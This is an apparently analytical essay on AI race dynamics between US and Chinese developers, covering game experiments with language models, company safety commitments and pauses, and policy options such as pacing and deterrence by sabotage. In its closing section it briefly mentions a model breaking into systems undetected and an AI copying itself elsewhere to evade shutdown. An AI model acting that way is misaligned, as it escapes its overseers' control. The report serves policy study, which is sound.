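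In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed, each against copies of itself. The table compares six of them with the human players. The seventh, another Gemini model, also played Unsafe most of the time.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
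| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% | Mostly Safe, whatever the maximum risk |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% | Usually opened Safe and responded to the opponent's last move |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% | Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, Safe when it was higher |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% | No clear pattern |
| **People** | 56% | Many different patterns |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 73% | Always Unsafe at 10%, about half the time at 90% |
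| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 83% | Always Unsafe at 10%, 70% of the time at 90% |

Claude Opus 5 followed the policy that earned the most points when it played a copy of itself, since two players who both choose Unsafe score slightly better at a 10% maximum and much worse at 60% or 90%. It isn't clear how well this policy would do against a person willing to win with one Unsafe move.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but didn't play like a person. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play. People as a group used all 11 and Claude Opus 5 used only two, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none. Some models were also much easier to predict than people. Given the state of the race, a statistical model predicted Claude Sonnet 5's next move with 92% accuracy (weighting Safe and Unsafe moves equally), but it did barely better than guessing for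 people (54%) and for GPT-5.4-nano (53%).

The researchers also ran races with three to five companies, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs and made the prompts longer, so these figures don't isolate the effect of an extra rival.

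The prompt's description of the company's executive mattered much more. Changing it from the most cautious of six levels to the most risk-taking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the models received an instruction and the people didn't, but it shows how easily a user can change what a model does.

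Models may also play without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They didn't run this test on the seven models in the main comparison. Stronger models would probably do better, but most of those seven were small, cheap versions.

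Playing a company in a game is different from advising a government, so this doesn't show that Gemini would tell a president to race. But models also differ in other strategic settings. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had frontier models play out nuclear crises and found systematic differences between them. It warned that the effects of using AI in such decisions could depend on which system is used.

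If a government asked an AI whether to race, the answer might therefore depend on the model and on how an official worded the question. An official who wanted a bold recommendation might get one by describing the country's leaders as bold. Before relying on such advice, a government should at least reword the question, ask other models, and check that each model can describe the situation correctly.

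### Role-playing exercises

Role-playing exercises put people in more complex situations than a choice between two buttons. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they helped design. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects, some in secret, as the game progresses towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

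No team delayed deploying such AI because of an imminent safety concern, even though the person running the game offered that choice in almost every session and many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to. Companies spent much of the game telling governments that safety was important, but neglected it themselves until near the end. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down or develop the AI jointly were rare, and players often broke them. Still, games usually went better when governments cooperated, or when players paused earlier, before AI became so powerful.

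The players who represented China took safety at least as seriously as those who represented the United States. This is poor evidence about how the Chinese government would act, because the players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans. But it does suggest that people who imagine themselves in China's position don't automatically choose to race regardless of the risk.

The 43 games are all plays of one game, whose design affects the result, so they are a poor basis for estimating probabilities in real races. If they were a random sample of real races, the absence of any last-minute delay would suggest that developers delay in fewer than about 7% of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, and gave the teams conditions for winning. In some games with a treaty, the person in charge secretly asked each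 team whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given players the idea. Many outcomes, including whether the final AI was safe, depended on dice and that person's judgement.

The findings also rest mainly on the memories of three people who designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. A better study would record every session, fix the rules in advance and recruit people who make such decisions for a living. Even so, it would measure only how often they take risks in a game, where mistakes don't lead to the loss of a real company or country.

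## What companies did to safety work under competition

Real AI companies have something to lose, and they have been racing one another in earnest since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their behaviour is the most direct evidence on the last premise of the race argument, that racing doesn't add more danger than it removes. The evidence is patchy, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

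### Why safety investment is hard to measure

AI companies publish few figures on how much money, staff, computing power and time they put into safety. One exception is OpenAI's disclosure in August 2026 that its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

A company can increase one kind of investment in safety work while reducing another. If it replaces human testers with automated tests, it may use more computing power but fewer people, and finish in days instead of months. An outsider who knows only how long the testing took can't tell whether it got better or worse.

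Safety spending can also grow and still fall behind the rest of a company's spending. If a company's total spending rises from $2 billion to $6 billion in a year while the share spent on safety falls from 10% to 5%, its safety budget grows from $200 million to $300 million. Whether $300 million is enough depends on how much more dangerous the company's models have become, which nobody can put in dollars. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* similarly finds that work on "responsible AI", a wider field that includes privacy and legal questions, is growing, but not as fast as companies are putting AI to use.

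The hardest problem in judging how competition affects safety work is that nobody can observe how OpenAI would build its models without Anthropic and Google. A developer without rivals might test for longer, but it might also become complacent, and its researchers who worry more about safety could not leave for a competitor.

The remaining evidence is individual decisions and the reasons people gave for them. Those reasons also warrant some suspicion, because a company that drops a promise looks better if it blames its rivals than if it admits the promise was getting expensive.

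### Shorter tests and a new clause at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called this "reckless". The Financial Times's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025).

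Competition is a likely cause, and the press accounts blamed it. OpenAI instead told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may well explain part of the change, but it is less convincing for tests in which human experts look for dangerous uses nobody has thought of, since those experts still need as much time to think as they did in 2023.

The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

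Competition is the stated cause here, but the clause only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards and doesn't show that it did. If every developer followed such a clause exactly, none would be the first to lower its safeguards. But one developer without such a rule could lower the standard for all the others.

In that revision, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). It would be a guess to attribute this change to competition.

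Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. The company explained that the first release was experimental, which isn't much of an excuse, since anyone could use the model in the meantime. Blaming competition for the delay would also be a guess, because it could have come from haste, bureaucracy or a low opinion of such documents.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

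Anthropic's case is the best documented. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. It removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

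Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that they are clearly safe, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
- **Little help from government.** Policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made no real headway at the federal level.
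- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic was blunter about its rivals in other statements. It blamed "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

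So competition is a stated cause, and the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the full argument. If one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a race it expected to get worse.

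The argument against slowing down alone is open to doubt. In Gan's model, a company that did so still made catastrophe somewhat less likely. In other models, a lone pause has less effect, and Anthropic may be right that losing the careful company would matter more than the time gained. But every company is inclined to judge itself that important.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with two that depend on its competitors. First, it will delay if it has built or is about to build a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. The delay will last until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. Second, if all its competitors with models that capable can make such a case, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can.

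Under these promises, companies would act much like the leader in the 2013 model, where a team can be only as careful as its lead allows. The promises don't cover a close race with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case. American companies overtake one another every few months, so the promise about having a clear lead may rarely apply.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. It also committed to maintaining or improving its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, so the revision weakened a promise about the future without removing any existing protection. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still think Anthropic broke its word. He thinks blaming competitive pressure alone isn't wrong but leaves a lot out.

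OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and some made theirs conditional on what competitors do. Companies retreated most from the commitments that would have made them fall behind in the race.

### When companies slowed down anyway

Later in 2026, two of those companies slowed down, though no promise required them to. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its coming Astra model might be able to do critical damage by hacking. The company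 also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that holding back hurt its competitive position, and it wants common rules because a developer that waits alone can lose ground. Its pause shows that a serious accident can outweigh the pressure to keep going, at least for a while. The pause is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the danger were just as great but nothing had gone wrong yet.

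On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that it too had delayed the start of training for its next model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier.

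Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a delay to its next AI model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors evidently don't always punish caution, although they may have taken the delay as a sign that the model was unusually powerful, and one day's share price is weak evidence. Nolan also reports that people in AI safety, once Anthropic's closest allies, were increasingly criticising the company at the time.

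Amodei has long argued that competition can make companies safer, in what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

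Something like this happened after Anthropic published its safety policy in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such documents. However, Amodei gives no figures for the effect on recruits, and he has a large financial interest in Anthropic's good reputation.

The main weakness of a race to the top is that it rewards only the safety work that outsiders can see. A job candidate can read a published policy but can't find out how many days a team spent testing an unreleased model. Companies could therefore publish more about safety while cutting the work behind it. In April 2025, OpenAI published a more detailed framework and testers complained about having too little time, which at least fits that description.

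Some visible commitments have produced real work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated method that could find holes in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal didn't require the company to slow down.

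The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's worries are sincere but thinks they come second to commercial ambition, since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The November delay is a partial answer, because the company lost time in a race it was leading, but the delay came 11 days after the listing.

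### Safety work in China

Chinese companies have been doing more safety work during the race, from a low starting point. Five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with at least one release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures cited in Thorbecke (2026), *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. Anthropic counted three of 13 for 2025, but the two lists differ, so the comparison is rough. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety also rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

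Like Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba took safety steps. Thorbecke reports that Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights in stages, and that Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep that version closed, because it can charge for a closed model.

It's unclear whether competition helped or hindered this safety work. Companies that want foreign customers have to address foreign concerns about safety, so competing for those customers could lead them to do more safety work. But Chinese officials were also preparing a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a company that expects regulation has good reason to start that work early.

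### What independent reviewers think

The Future of Life Institute rates nine AI companies in its Safety Index, most recently in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from published documents, test results and questionnaire answers. Seven AI and governance experts from outside the companies then graded each company in each area from A to F, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The scores in the table come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

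| Rank | Company | Overall grade | One of the reviewers' complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | It withdrew its pledge to pause |
| 2 | **OpenAI** | C (2.28) | Its leaders can overrule its safety advisers |
| 3 | **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | It's unclear who besides executives could stop a release |
| 4 | **Meta** | Between C and F | It suppresses dissent |
| 5–6 | **Z.ai and Alibaba** | Between C and F | They have published no full safety framework |
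| 7 | **xAI** | F | It shows no sign of a meaningful safety team |
| 8 | **DeepSeek** | F | It has published no full safety framework |
| 9 | **Mistral** | F | Its leaders play down the gravest risks |

The three leaders are American-owned, but two Chinese companies rank above Elon Musk's xAI, and the French company Mistral ranks last. So American developers are not always more careful than Chinese ones. The reviewers attribute Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own choices.

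Meta rose from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Both companies were trying to catch the same three leaders, so competition can't be the only thing that determines how careful a company is, and managers still have some choice.

All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The best grade was a D+, and six companies got an F, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute.

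The index mostly measures what companies disclose, so a company that does good work without disclosing it will score badly. The reviewers' individual grades are secret, and the institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023. The evidence stops at June 3, 2026, which leaves out the summer's break-ins, both American slowdowns and most of the recent Chinese work. Despite these limits, the index is the most useful comparison of its kind because it applies the same questions to companies in both countries.

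### Rival companies or a rival country?

Most of the pressure in these cases came from other companies, although the race argument is about China. Thorbecke observes that the fiercest pressure on Silicon Valley's leaders since ChatGPT seems to have come from one another, but that they often say China leaves them no choice. City AM lists the rivals OpenAI was trying to outrun in 2025 as Google, Meta and xAI. TechBriefly mentions China's DeepSeek, but as a company whose free models might take OpenAI's customers.

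The size of the American lead supports this reading. If OpenAI had been worried only about China, it could have spent several more weeks on testing and still been months ahead. Cutting tests to a few days makes sense if a competitor may release something better next week.

In none of the cases so far did fear of China, rather than of another company, clearly reduce safety work. One that comes close is Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the decision by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. But the decision relaxed a limit on how people may use Google's AI and didn't reduce the testing of its models. Google also stood to win military contracts.

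In his November essay, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Fear of China thus limits how far he is willing to slow down, but it probably isn't why the delay was no longer than six weeks. If China is three to nine months behind, six weeks is well within that limit. The same delay is a much bigger sacrifice in the competition with OpenAI.

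Fear of China probably matters more in politics. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from burdensome state laws, arguing that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with them. Later that year Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. The fund said such laws would help China win the race. The argument doesn't always work. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and New York's governor signed a weakened version of the safety bill that December.

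Lobbyists have a good reason to talk about China rather than rival American companies. If OpenAI's only worry were losing customers to Google, it should welcome a law that made both of them test for three months, since neither would fall behind the other. The best remaining objection is that the law wouldn't bind a foreign rival. That objection is fair if the rule would use up most of the American lead, but weak if it would delay companies by two weeks.

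Fear of China can reduce safety work indirectly. Politicians who fear losing the race pass fewer rules, and without rules each company has to worry about what its competitors will do. Anthropic cited both the government's shift towards competitiveness and pressure from rivals as reasons for withdrawing its promise.

### Evidence from structural biology

The best evidence that racing causes worse work comes from a study of scientists who map the shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where these scientists deposit their results. Unlike AI, this field has records of when each team worked on each protein, which show who was racing whom, and objective measures of the quality of each result, such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve.

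Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by its predicted citations, based on facts that scientists could have known before they started. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to involve a race than projects at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential projects more than two months faster, and the quality of the results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical high-potential project was worse than about three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

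Important proteins may be harder to map, so Hill and Stein adjusted for difficulty, which barely changed the result. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first and publish only about 20% of their results in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. Quality fell less steeply with potential in their work than in other scientists' work, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

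In an experiment, Hill and Stein described projects to scientists in several fields and randomly varied how competitive each project seemed. Scientists who believed a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Later teams eventually repaired most of the damage, usually by repeating the whole experiment at about $120,000 each time. This cost more than letting the first team take its time would have. Hill and Stein put the total since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or very roughly 19,000 to 55,000 repeated experiments.

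Some of the rush among structural biologists was also unnecessary. Hill and Stein surveyed 877 of them and found that they greatly overestimated both the chance of being beaten by a rival and how much it would hurt them, according to iSchools. If AI companies make the same mistake, they cut more corners on safety than self-interest justifies.

AI companies face much the same choice as these scientists. They work in secret, the first to finish gets most of the reward, and every extra week of checking might let someone else win. Their temptation to rush is greater in one respect, because a model may look no different if the company skipped half its safety tests than if it had passed them all, whereas anyone who looks at the quality scores can see that a protein map is poor.

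Other differences make it unwise to apply the 0.7 to AI. An AI company that causes a disaster can lose its customers or face prosecution, whereas a biologist with a blurry protein map loses very little, so companies have more reason to be careful. Thousands of small teams map proteins, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI. And the study concerns rivalry between individual scientists, so it doesn't show whether fear of another country has the same effect. The direction of the effect does carry over, as does the finding that the most important projects were the most rushed. In AI, those projects are also the most dangerous, and a later team may not be able to redo a careless superintelligence as it could a careless protein map.

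### Does racing add more danger than it removes?

Competition has probably made AI companies do less safety work than they would have without close rivals. Anthropic has said competition had this effect on its promise to pause, OpenAI's rules allow for the possibility, and the biologists behaved the same way when they raced. Nobody knows how large the effect is, but it hasn't stopped safety work from growing, and it didn't stop two leading companies from slowing down in 2026 when they were frightened.

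However, a small effect is not enough to support Premise 5, which requires racing to remove at least as much danger as it adds. The only danger racing can remove is that of a Chinese lead. Most of the corner-cutting came from American companies trying to beat one another, and it reduces that danger only to the extent that it widens the American lead. Some of what American companies gain by hurrying reaches Chinese developers anyway, through distillation and published research.

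The premise is therefore more likely false than true if it means that American companies should go faster than they do now, or race to build superintelligence. It is easier to defend if it means only that the United States shouldn't stop while China continues, because in that case the danger of a Chinese lead is real and the extra haste is avoidable. People who use the argument to oppose a few more weeks of testing are relying on the first meaning, which the companies' record does little to support.

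## What each answer means for racing, slowing, deterrence and agreement

Americans who agree that China is a dangerous rival still disagree about what to do, largely because they differ on whether anyone will be able to control very advanced AI. People who expect the winner of the race to control its AI tend to favour racing. Those who think control is possible but will take longer to learn than building the AI favour slowing down. Those who think nobody could control a superintelligence want to stop everyone from building one, by threats or by agreement.

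### Racing to win

The official American strategy is to race. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the White House's July 2025 plan, "Winning the AI Race", has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the thinking behind it to 2021 and 2022, when a general American worry about misuse of AI narrowed to China. Officials feared that China would reach AGI first and use it as a "strategic tool" to gain "unspecified advantages", and they took for granted that AGI could be used this way.

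If that assumption is wrong, a state gains nothing by racing. In the small game with invented payoffs, a state whose rival was holding back had to be more than 80% sure of controlling its AI for racing to be the better choice, and nobody has evidence for that much confidence about superintelligence. Racing could also start the war it is meant to prevent. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent. Taiwan makes most of the world's best AI chips, so an attack there would also hurt American AI development.

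Supporters of racing can reply that a country which holds back while its rival doesn't will have to live with whatever the rival builds. That is a good reason to keep up in cyber defence and drones, but it gives no reason to be confident that superintelligence can be controlled.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps:

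1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives an outside team, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. The team checks that the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
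3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept independent evaluators too. Elon Musk also responded favourably.

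The plan assumes that developers can learn to control advanced AI if they have more time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He says a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, which left researchers little to study. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. The experiment in which Claude agents reduced ten known failures in a small model suggests that researchers could use the time well, at least on problems they can measure.

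In his November follow-up, Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei wants US states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with it. On China, Amodei backs three bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with most of this but doubts Amodei's belief that good management and moderate caution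 can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, pacing at the speed Amodei has in mind would delay a loss of control but not prevent it.

Another problem is making companies comply. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a fair criticism of the first step alone, and Amodei's call for a law partly answers it. Without such a law, an evaluator who finds something alarming can report it but can't stop the training run.

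*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists what else is missing. The industry hasn't agreed on what "paced" research means. It could be a limit on capabilities, on computing power or on how companies divide their resources between new and existing models. Companies would then need a way to check one another's compliance, and the science of verification is young. Finally, the government would have to want pacing and remove legal obstacles to it. Some people argue that President Trump could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Leicht warns that if even one major developer defected, the world would face almost as much risk as before.

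The complaint about pacing that gets the most attention is that it would help China, as *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues. Amodei's answer is that democracies can slow only by the size of their lead.

### How to spend a six-month lead

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a country with a two-year lead spending six months of it on safety, which would leave a comfortable margin of 18 months. The real American lead is probably between three and nine months, so the margin would be much thinner.

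Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese companies. If the American companies stopped and the Chinese companies continued at the normal American pace, the lead would be gone in six months. If the American companies slowed to half speed instead, the lead would last 12 months, in which they would do six months' worth of development. Either way, they would gain six extra months for safety work. Slowing to half speed is probably better, because researchers would have new models to study.

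More generally, let *L* be the lead in months, *f* the American speed as a fraction of full speed, and *r* the Chinese speed on the same scale. As long as *r* is greater than *f*, the lead lasts *L*/(*r* − *f*) months and gives the Americans

*L*(1 − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

months of extra time. The table shows what this means if American companies work at half speed.

| True lead | Chinese speed | Lead is gone after | Extra time for safety |
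|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 100% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 125% | 8 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 125% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 75% | 24 months | 12 months |

The danger is that the Americans won't know which row they are in. Suppose they go at half speed for 12 months because they believe they are six months ahead. If they are really three months ahead and China speeds up by 25%, they will finish the year six months behind.

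A cautious government would therefore use only part of the lead it thinks it has. If the true lead is equally likely to be anything from three to nine months, and Chinese companies move at the normal American pace, a six-month delay has a 50% chance of putting China ahead. The chance falls to 17% for a four-month delay and to zero for a three-month delay. Measuring the lead more accurately would allow more time for safety. So would checking the lead every month and speeding up again if it shrank faster than expected, provided the government noticed the change quickly.

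The last row of the table, where Chinese developers also slow down, may be the most realistic. If they depend on copying American models, an American slowdown leaves them less to copy, as tilmanr and Schaeffer argued. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests for this reason that the United States might be able to pace its AI development alone, but calls the idea speculation. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign release comes from the public capabilities of American models. This measurement would be much more useful to the debate than another benchmark score.

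In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American advantage should not be measured in months. Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so this might make American research 1.9 times as fast as China's if both sides had equally good AI.

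On these figures, research speed grows with roughly the square root of computing power. An American company that had used up its whole lead could therefore match its Chinese rival's research speed with 29% of its chips and use the rest for safety work and serving customers. With 57%, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast as its rival and pull ahead again. On this view, Amodei's limit is too strict, because a country that can regain its lead doesn't need to preserve every month of it.

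This makes pacing look feasible, but that conclusion depends on comparing one American company with one Chinese company. If three equal Chinese companies pooled their chips, the American company's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. Parrack also admits that a lead means little if China can steal the models, and says American companies are not on course to stop a determined state from doing so. Pacing would give them time to improve their security. It might also slow them less than it seems to, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release.

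### What safety rules would cost

Most proposed AI laws would require much less than pacing. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic risks.

Alexander started from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, and guessed that similar tests would cost a large company $25 million. Training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for future requirements such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If the United States could train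 a model ten times as large as China's without these requirements, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

Alexander also estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power equals a lead of one to two years. On the logarithmic scale that such comparisons use, losing 2% of computing power is 0.9% of a tenfold loss, so the rules would set the United States back by three to six days.

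The 1% is the weakest input because it comes from informal conversations. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. If a law added that much to the cost of all of a company's computing, the same conversion gives a loss of one to two months. Rules that impose delays could also reduce the lead more than rules that add expense. If companies had to wait six weeks before training a new model, they would lose six weeks of their lead however many chips they had, but a rule that delayed only the public release might not slow research at all.

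So Alexander's estimate is reasonable for the rules he had in mind, but it doesn't cover pacing, which slows development on purpose. His figures do show that some priorities in this debate are odd. By his account, letting China buy advanced American chips would cut America's computing advantage from at least ten times to about two. With the same conversion, that would shorten the American lead by eight to 17 months, around 80 times as much as the safety rules would. Some people who oppose safety rules because of China have supported the sales.

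Safety rules might widen the US lead over China. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and requiring chips to report their location would make them harder to smuggle.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that doesn't trust its rival to slow down could threaten to wreck the rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance could start by spying on the project and using covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs. If those failed, it could attack power stations or bomb data centres.

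The strategy's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on whether AI can be a tool of a state. China has a reason to stop an American superintelligence project either way, because it would be at the mercy of the United States if the Americans kept control and in danger along with everyone else if they didn't. In the small game, China's payoff for holding back was −1 in the first case and −4 in the second.

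A threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing even if the sabotage isn't certain. Suppose the United States is 90% sure of controlling its AI, so that racing alone is worth 0.5 to it, and suppose sabotage would leave it with −1. Racing is then worth less than holding back if the chance of sabotage is above one third. If the United States were completely sure of control, the chance would have to be above one half.

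A state would struggle to know when to act against a rival's AI project. Everyone can agree on what a missile launch looks like, but a training run that will produce a superintelligence may look from outside like one that will produce a better chatbot. Anthropic discovered a break-in by one of its own models months late, so a foreign spy agency is unlikely to judge a secret project reliably. Acting too early could start a war between nuclear powers over a project that would only have produced a better chatbot, while waiting too long could give the AI time to copy itself elsewhere, so that bombing the data centre wouldn't help.

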